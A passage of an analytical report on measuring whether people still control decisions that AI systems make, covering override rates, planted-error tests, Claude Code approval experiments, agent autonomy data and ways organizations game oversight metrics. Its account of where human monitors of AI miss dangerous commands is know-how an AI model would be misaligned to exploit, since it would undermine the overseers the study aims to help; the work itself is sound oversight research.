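The researchers compared workers within the same company, so a bad year for one employer cannot explain the result. They found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people used Claude in more automated ways. But the method cannot rule out a shock that hit a company's young programmers harder than its young receptionists. Critics pointed to higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and noted that the decline began when few employers were using the new models. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024.

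Those two studies tested for broad effects, so they do not contradict a decline confined to young people in certain jobs. The Danish data also end before AI agents were in wide use. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* cites newer research, published by Anthropic in March, that still suggests slower hiring of younger workers into some exposed roles but limited effects on overall unemployment.

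In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million that the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict (reported by Irwin and Brown, 2026, in *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

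The actual fall therefore accounts for less than half of the gap. The other 800,000 jobs are projected growth that did not happen, so the estimate depends on whether white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. The report attributes most of the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it barely changed in the wider economy. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

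In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* (Farrahi and Enfeldt, 2026) reports that registered unemployment in Sweden has risen by 45% in white-collar occupations since November 2022 and fallen by 6% in blue-collar ones. Earlier Swedish downturns hit blue-collar workers hardest. Among white-collar occupations, unemployment rose by 47% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 10% in moderately exposed ones. But an economic downturn and higher interest rates coincided with the arrival of generative AI, and Farrahi and Enfeldt stress that exposure does not measure adoption or prove that AI caused the rise.

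Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that young people are having more trouble getting jobs exposed to AI. They are weaker evidence that AI is the main reason, and they contain no information about what workers still in those jobs are allowed to decide.

### Why authority is missing from the data

Government statisticians classify jobs mainly by the work people perform. A Cigna doctor who read every file and one who signed denials after 1.2 seconds would have the same occupation code, and probably the same title and salary. The codes also change slowly. Autor and Thompson note that American agencies did not recognize "data scientist" as an occupation before 2018, and Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes a similar problem with other work created by new technologies. Faster updates would help count new jobs but would not show when people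 in existing jobs had stopped making decisions.

O\*NET asks workers how much freedom they have to make decisions, but it publishes averages for each occupation and updates them only every few years. If software took over decisions at half of all employers, the average would hide the difference between those employers and the rest. The exposure indices of Felten and Eloundou do not use these answers.

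Task-exposure indices also miss how tasks depend on each other, because they rate each task separately. An index might list a payment reviewer's work as two tasks, comparing the application with records and deciding whether to pay. If software takes over the comparison, the index would show one task automated and one still done by a person. But a reviewer who no longer sees the records has also lost some control over the decision.

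Goal setting does not appear in the reviewer's task list because managers or suppliers choose the rules for payment. A researcher could rate the equivalent task in a manager's job, but the rating would only estimate whether AI could help write the rules faster, not whether the manager had started accepting a supplier's default rules. Like the older task models, the model by Banerjee and colleagues does not fully explain how companies divide formal decision rights between people and machines.

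Employment can rise even as workers lose discretion, as it did in ride-hailing. Amazon hired huge numbers of warehouse workers while its inventory systems removed much of the thinking from the job. Autor and Thompson quote an undercover worker there who said in 2013, "we don't think for ourselves". Employment statistics would have shown only that the occupation was growing and poorly paid.

Many people who lose control to an organization never worked for it, so its payroll doesn't include them. The advertisers whose targets changed meaning were Google's customers, and the unemployed people whom Polish software sorted into profiles were members of the public.

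### Three offices with the same exposure score

Suppose three offices each employ 40 people to review applications for payment, and each buys software that proposes an outcome for every application.

At office A, the reviewers still check forms, write letters and meet applicants, but they must follow the software's proposal. If they think it is wrong, they can only ask the supplier to change it. At office B, any reviewer can change an outcome, and the staff meet every month to revise the rules the software follows. Office C dismisses 38 of its 40 reviewers. The remaining two write the rules, read a daily sample of decisions and all appeals, and can stop payments at any time.

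| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers before and after | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 2 |
| Monthly pay per reviewer | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Exposure score | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Who sets the rules | Supplier | Reviewers | The two remaining reviewers |
| Who can change an outcome | Supplier, on request | Any reviewer | Either remaining reviewer |

A, B and C have the same exposure score because the score is assigned by occupation. A payroll study would show a difference at C, which still controls its software, but none between A and B.

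Office C's arrangement is bad for its former staff, and an applicant might prefer 40 reviewers who disagree to two with so much power. But if the software began rejecting valid applications, the two reviewers at office C could correct it the same day, while the 40 at office A would have to wait for the supplier.

### What pay and surveys can reveal

Employment and pay matter for influence in a different way, through their effect on the labor share:

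labor share = total pay ÷ total income from production

If each of the three offices produces $400,000 of income a month, A and B each have a labor share of 50%, because each pays its workers $200,000. At office C, pay drops to $10,000 and the labor share to 2.5%. The reviewers at A and B could still strike for a say over the software, but the 38 people who left office C could not.

If a whole economy became like office C, the fall in labor share would be a serious warning of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if every company kept firm control of its software. But labor share also falls when companies gain the market power to raise prices, and statisticians have to estimate how much of a self-employed driver's income counts as pay, so the measure would need careful reading. It would also give no warning about office A, because workers there keep their bargaining power for as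 long as the office needs them.

The loss of entry-level jobs could weaken human decision authority later. McKinsey argues that managers develop judgment through years of supervised practice and correcting errors, much of it in junior roles. The hiring data could therefore be an early sign that managers will supervise in name only, though it would take years to find out.

Surveys of job autonomy measure authority more directly. Respondents to Britain's Skills and Employment Survey rate how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and what quality standards they work to. The share who reported a great deal of influence over how they did their tasks fell from 57% in 1992 to 43% in 2001, and was still 43% in 2006. Later rounds found further declines. Headcounts and qualifications would not have revealed the initial drop, because British employment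 grew between 1992 and 2001 and the surveys found that jobs required more skill. Computers spread during those years, but so did performance targets and closer supervision, and the survey data cannot separate their effects.

The European Working Conditions Survey asks whether people can choose the order, method and speed of their work, and whether they can influence decisions important to it. Workers in Nordic countries have consistently reported more discretion than those in much of southern and eastern Europe. Since employers in these countries can buy much the same technology, the difference suggests that management and labor institutions also affect how much discretion workers have.

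Some evidence suggests that workers can delegate tasks to AI without losing autonomy. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their recent conversations. Those who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about its effect over the next year on six aspects of their work, including autonomy. However, the survey measured expectations rather than outcomes, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Many had probably chosen what to delegate. A reviewer at office A, whose employer made that choice for her, might answer differently.

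People can also willingly delegate more work to AI than they can follow. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even nontechnical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case because it builds the agents it uses. But its employees could truthfully tell a survey that they decide how to do their work, even if they had read only part of what their agents did.

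The same problem affects any survey that asks people about their own authority. A reviewer who signs every proposal may sincerely answer that she decides which applications to pay, because her signature releases the money. Asking how she does her work would probably distinguish office A from office B, but it would be less useful for finding out who wrote the rules, since she may not know. The sample would also exclude the applicants.

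## Measuring whether people still decide

A survey can show whether reviewers believe they decide which applications to pay. An office has to test reviewers to find out whether they actually do, for example by adding a few wrong proposals to their queue and counting how many they catch. The table lists seven indicators of whether people can stop or change decisions, whether they do so, and whether they can still change the goal.

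| Indicator | What to count | Who holds the data | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share behind an approval gate | Decisions that take effect only after a person acts, out of all decisions | The organization; anyone, for public software projects | A signature counts even if nobody read the file |
| Override rate | Decisions that people change, out of those they review | The organization | A random change counts as much as a correction |
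| Review time per case | Median time between opening a case and deciding it | Whoever keeps the software's logs | An open file may be unread, and an easy case needs little time |
| Detection of planted errors | Deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch | Whoever runs the test | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Time to change the goal | Time from a decision to change the goal until test cases come out differently | The organization and its supplier | A fast change helps only the people allowed to order it |
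| Ability to work without the system | Output and accuracy with the software switched off | The organization, if it holds drills | A planned drill is easier than a real failure |
| Success of appeals | How many people appeal, how many win, and how long it takes | The organization, courts and outside reviewers | People who never appeal leave no trace |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes several tests of whether people who supervise AI in software security still decide, including planted faults and timed drills in halting a system.

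### Approvals that an agent gave

Software companies keep unusually complete records of approvals. Many require a second person to approve a programmer's proposed change before it goes into the product. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined this approval step at his own London startup, where he and two engineers direct many AI coding agents.

From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 changes that entered the main version of the product, apart from routine updates by bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's, so the company scored 100% on the first indicator. But for 71 of the changes (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which. If the engineers made every other decision recorded under their names, people decided between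 73% and 100% of the changes. Manji recommends recording who made a decision separately from which account submitted it.

This was one small company, but records of public software projects raise similar questions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a recorded review for 71% of changes that agents had written. Agents alone reviewed 58% of those reviewed changes, people alone reviewed 8%, and both reviewed the rest. A person therefore left a visible review on about 30% of all agent-written changes, though people may have read others without commenting.

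A low share can also be a sensible choice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that accept some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of the tests that agents wrote but only 25% of the bug fixes, which suggests they reserved review for riskier changes. An office that reports this indicator should therefore report it separately for decisions with serious consequences.

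### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the software is wrong in a share m of cases. A reviewer catches a share d of those errors and wrongly changes a share f of the correct outputs. Then

override rate = m × d + (1 − m) × f

The table compares two reviewers who each handle 10,000 outputs from software that is wrong 5% of the time. The careful reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs. The other changes 5% of outputs at random.

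| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 400 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 95 | 475 |
| Override rate | 4.95% | 5% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 195 | 950 |

The two override rates are almost identical, but the random reviewer catches one error in twenty and leaves nearly twice as many wrong outcomes as the 500 that would occur with no reviewer.

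The formula also supports the objection that frequent intervention may only reflect a bad system. The same careful reviewer would override 16.8% of cases if the software were wrong 20% of the time, but 1.8% if it were wrong 1% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. The additional reviews for the first system added work without giving anyone more authority.

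An override rate is more useful when the software's error rate is known, because reviewers cannot have caught more errors than they made changes. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers change only 1%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. Ghanem takes this to the extreme, concluding that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". Without an error rate, the Polish clerks' override rate of under 4% is little help in estimating how many bad profiles they let stand.

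Finding the error rate takes an audit, in which an expert rechecks a sample of cases that must include some the reviewer left alone. A reviewer who corrected only the most obvious tenth of errors would look perfect in an audit of overrides, because every change would be right. Audits also become more expensive as software improves. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below q takes about 3/q audited cases, all error-free. That means about 300 cases for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

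### Careless and sensible reasons for a quick review

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One checks it against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. A manager who saw only the times might reward the second analyst.

But a fall in review time can also be justified. In Lijo's model, κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, q is the software's error rate, and q† is the rate below which checking is not worth the time. The best time to spend on a case is

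V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

With Lijo's values of 5 minutes for κ and 0.85% for q†, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each case when the software is wrong 10% of the time, and about four minutes when it is wrong 2% of the time. If the true rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 2%, she spends about four minutes on each case, and errors get past her in about 4.3% of cases instead of 0.85%. The logs would look the same as those of a well-informed reviewer whose software is wrong only 2% of the time.

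Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs with nine figures each. When he told it that errors were one-tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. This shows how understating the error rate can shorten a review, but it is not direct evidence about people.

Experiments also suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that spelled out an agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

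Review time is most useful for identifying impossibly fast reviews. An office could time a few careful reviewers and investigate anyone who regularly works far faster. This check would have been enough to raise questions about Cigna's review time of 1.2 seconds per claim.

### Guns and bombs that are only pictures

Airports have the longest large-scale experience of planting errors. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors. "Threat image projection" software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software shows whether the threat was fictional. According to Hofer and Schwaninger, a message also appears when the screener misses a fictional threat. The images also give screeners practice, which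 is useful because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these pictures, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many pictures it takes to tell a good screener from a lucky one. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has

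new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, required 93 pictures per screener. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum the researchers recommend before a score has consequences for someone, required 159. In the last six months, even 0.7 required 189, because most screeners scored so high that the test hardly distinguished between them. They may have become better at the job or only learned to recognize the pictures.

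If similar numbers applied to an office that planted two errors a week in each reviewer's queue, the office would need almost a year to get a rough idea of how well any one reviewer catches errors. It could assess the whole team much sooner by pooling the results.

The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the projected pictures was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the pictures than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

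Poor images probably explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic or flawed when the threat was among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it was in a bag. Offices that plant errors by copying old mistakes into new files could have the same problem if the dates or names don't fit the new file.

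The airport's scores also omit false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons, such as oversized bottles, so the researchers could not count the mistaken rejections. The test therefore measured d but not f in the override formula, and someone who rejected every bag would get a perfect score. To measure f, a payment office would need to include in its test some applications that an expert had already found correct.

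### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic has run a similar test on people who supervise Claude Code. The tool previously asked users to approve each action by default, and they approved 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so users could reach that rate either by reviewing each one carefully or by clicking without reading.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

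Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default in August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests lead to careless clicking but pointed out that the automated check still let 11% of the commands through.

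Based on the published counts, adding human review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). The commands that were hard for the software to catch seem to have been hard for people as well.

Ghanem proposes measuring this kind of overlap directly:

overlap = share of the machine's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses

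A reviewer who misses 20% of planted errors but 60% of the errors the machine makes itself has an overlap of 3 (60% divided by 20%). A planted-error test alone would make her look far more useful than she is. An organization would need an audit to find the machine's own errors, so planted errors reduce the need for audits but don't replace them.

The decline over a session suggests that the timing of a test matters, because a test at the start of a shift would miss it. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss center for aviation security research, cites airport data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

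When Claude presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. They may be paying more attention to the overall approach than to single commands. If so, an average rejection rate across plans and commands would hide the decisions they care about most.

### Changing course, working unaided and appealing

An office could measure how quickly people can change a goal by submitting the same 100 test applications every morning. Suppose managers decide on Monday to accept a new kind of document. By Thursday 80 of the results have changed, but the other 20 take another week because one server still runs the old version. The change took ten days, though the supplier might report three. The result also depends on who asks, because reviewers might make the same request and never see it carried out, however quickly managers get their way. An emergency stop needs a separate test,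 since it took the Citigroup trader almost 14 minutes to end the selling.

Ghanem recommends that reviewers regularly practice without the machine and that someone measure how many faults they catch when they do. These drills can also measure capacity. If 20 reviewers decide 4,000 applications a day with software and 600 without it, they can maintain 15% of normal output. That is enough to handle 500 urgent applications a day, but not 2,000.

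People who do poorly in a drill may still be in control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of chatbot use, observe that someone who has satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is not necessarily less empowered. In their view, losing a skill matters if people needed it to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. Reviewers may not need to add up figures by hand, but they cannot know when to reject the software's proposal if they can no longer tell a valid claim from an invalid one.

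Assessing appeals also takes more than one number. Suppose an office wrongly rejects 1,000 people, of whom 20 appeal and 18 win. The success rate is 90%, but appeals correct only 1.8% of the errors. Another office also wrongly rejects 1,000 people, but 300 appeal and 150 win. Its success rate is 50%, yet appeals correct 15% of its errors. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, warns that a high correction rate is not proof of good oversight. Ahn would also look at how many people appeal, how easy and fast appealing is, and whether a different reviewer hears the case.

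### How much people let AI agents do alone

The most detailed published data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether they seem to have given up control or taken more therefore depends on whether one counts approvals or interruptions. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

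Users interrupt Claude for several reasons, not only to correct it. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or corrected something; in 17%, Claude was slow or doing too much; and in 5%, the user changed the requirements. Only the changes in requirements clearly involved setting goals.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). These figures come from Claude's classification of each action. Spot checks showed that it sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved, so 73% is an upper estimate, but the companies might also review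 an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

These data also support the objection about bad systems. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because less went wrong.

How much people decide also changes quickly. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. People may supervise other companies' agents more closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

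### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for a more personal loss of authority in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An AI tool rated each conversation for its potential to cause any of these, so no researcher had to read users' messages.

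Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Rates were higher for topics such as relationships. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send Claude's words unchanged. Some later regretted the messages, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

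In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users rated the moderate and severe cases more favorably than the average conversation. Staff approval could therefore mislead employers who use it to judge their software, because people may be happiest with a system that makes decisions for them.

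The study measured the potential for harm in single conversations. It usually could not establish what people did next, or whether someone who asked for a script had already decided what to say. It also covered individuals, so it cannot show whether people as a group are losing influence over companies or governments.

### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of decision authority directly. For the economy, they propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and the share of national income that goes to AI, counted separately from labor and capital. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content people still create. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in making policy and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people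 can still understand it.

Suppose boards sign 500 major decisions in a year. AI systems drafted 400 of them, and the boards changed eight of those drafts. AI made none of the decisions if we credit whoever signed them, but 392, or 78%, if we credit AI with every draft the boards left unchanged. The true figure depends on how often the boards would have chosen differently with more time or information. One proposed way to help estimate this is to plant errors in drafts and see whether boards catch them. This would be hard to carry out because few boards would agree to receive deliberately bad proposals for a decision as important as a merger.

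Unsupervised spending by agents is hard to measure from public records. Some agents already pay for data and computing through x402, a payment protocol whose transactions appear on public blockchains, and the records list hundreds of millions of payments. However, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that interested parties can inflate the count at almost no cost and that nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that these payments look the same as other authorized transfers, so a count is only an upper limit. Companies could provide better figures from their own accounts by reporting how much their agents may spend without approval and how much they do spend.

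*Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity, unlike a company, has no central authority or explicit objectives, so there is nothing definite to compare its results with. The paper defines humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. One rough measure of this capacity would be the time between a public decision and a change in what automated systems do. Drivers in most European Union countries, for example, are still waiting for the 2024 rules on ride-hailing software, although governments, not the software, caused that delay.

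### How organizations could game the numbers

Most of these indicators become less useful once someone's pay or license depends on them. If a regulator required a 5% override rate, reviewers could meet it by changing cases at random. They could meet a minimum review time by leaving files open without reading them. A company could raise its share of decisions behind a gate by requiring signatures on trivial ones. A company with 1,000 important automated decisions and no gates would score 0%, but if it added 9,000 trivial decisions with a signature on each, it would score 90%.

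Planted errors are harder to game, but people can still game them. Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores, which gives screeners a reason to look for signs of a projected picture instead of for weapons. Ghanem advises keeping test cases confidential and replacing them regularly. An outside body could choose the cases so that managers could not pick easy ones. Whoever runs the test must also withdraw the planted case before it does harm. Airports show the screener the bag again without the fictional weapon, and Anthropic changed only the text its testers saw.

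Using several indicators together makes them harder to game. Staff could meet an override quota by overriding decisions at random, but their errors would show up in cases where an expert had already found the original decision correct.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Organizations control most of the data and may prefer not to collect it, because a record showing that reviewers catch 14% of dangerous errors would help anyone suing them. Citigroup did not monitor its traders' overrides, and Uber gave the Dutch appeal judges no figures on its reviews. The judges held this against Uber, which gives other companies a reason to start measuring.

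### What outsiders could collect now

Researchers can already study who reviews changes in public software projects and which tools developers publish for AI agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classifies 177,000 of these tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, and tracks the share of each type over time. A growing share of tools for acting would show that agents are becoming able to do more, but not whether users require them to ask permission before acting.

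In content moderation, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms such as Facebook to explain their decisions in a public database and to state whether each decision was automated. The platforms fill in the entries themselves, and an entry for a human decision doesn't show how long the person spent reviewing the content. Courts and outside reviewers also publish some appeal results, which researchers could compare with the number of decisions an organization makes.

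People affected by an automated system can pool their records. Drivers did so for the study of Uber's pay, and smec used data from its clients' campaigns to measure how quickly Google's new bidding took effect. Unions could survey their members about decision authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* offers a 36-item questionnaire that covers this, though nobody has yet tested it in workplaces.

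Measuring review times, planting errors and running drills without the software all require access to the organization. Financial regulators are well placed to ask for the results because they already inspect banks' records and can demand new ones. A regulator could start by asking a bank how many errors it planted in its reviewers' queues last year and how many the reviewers caught.
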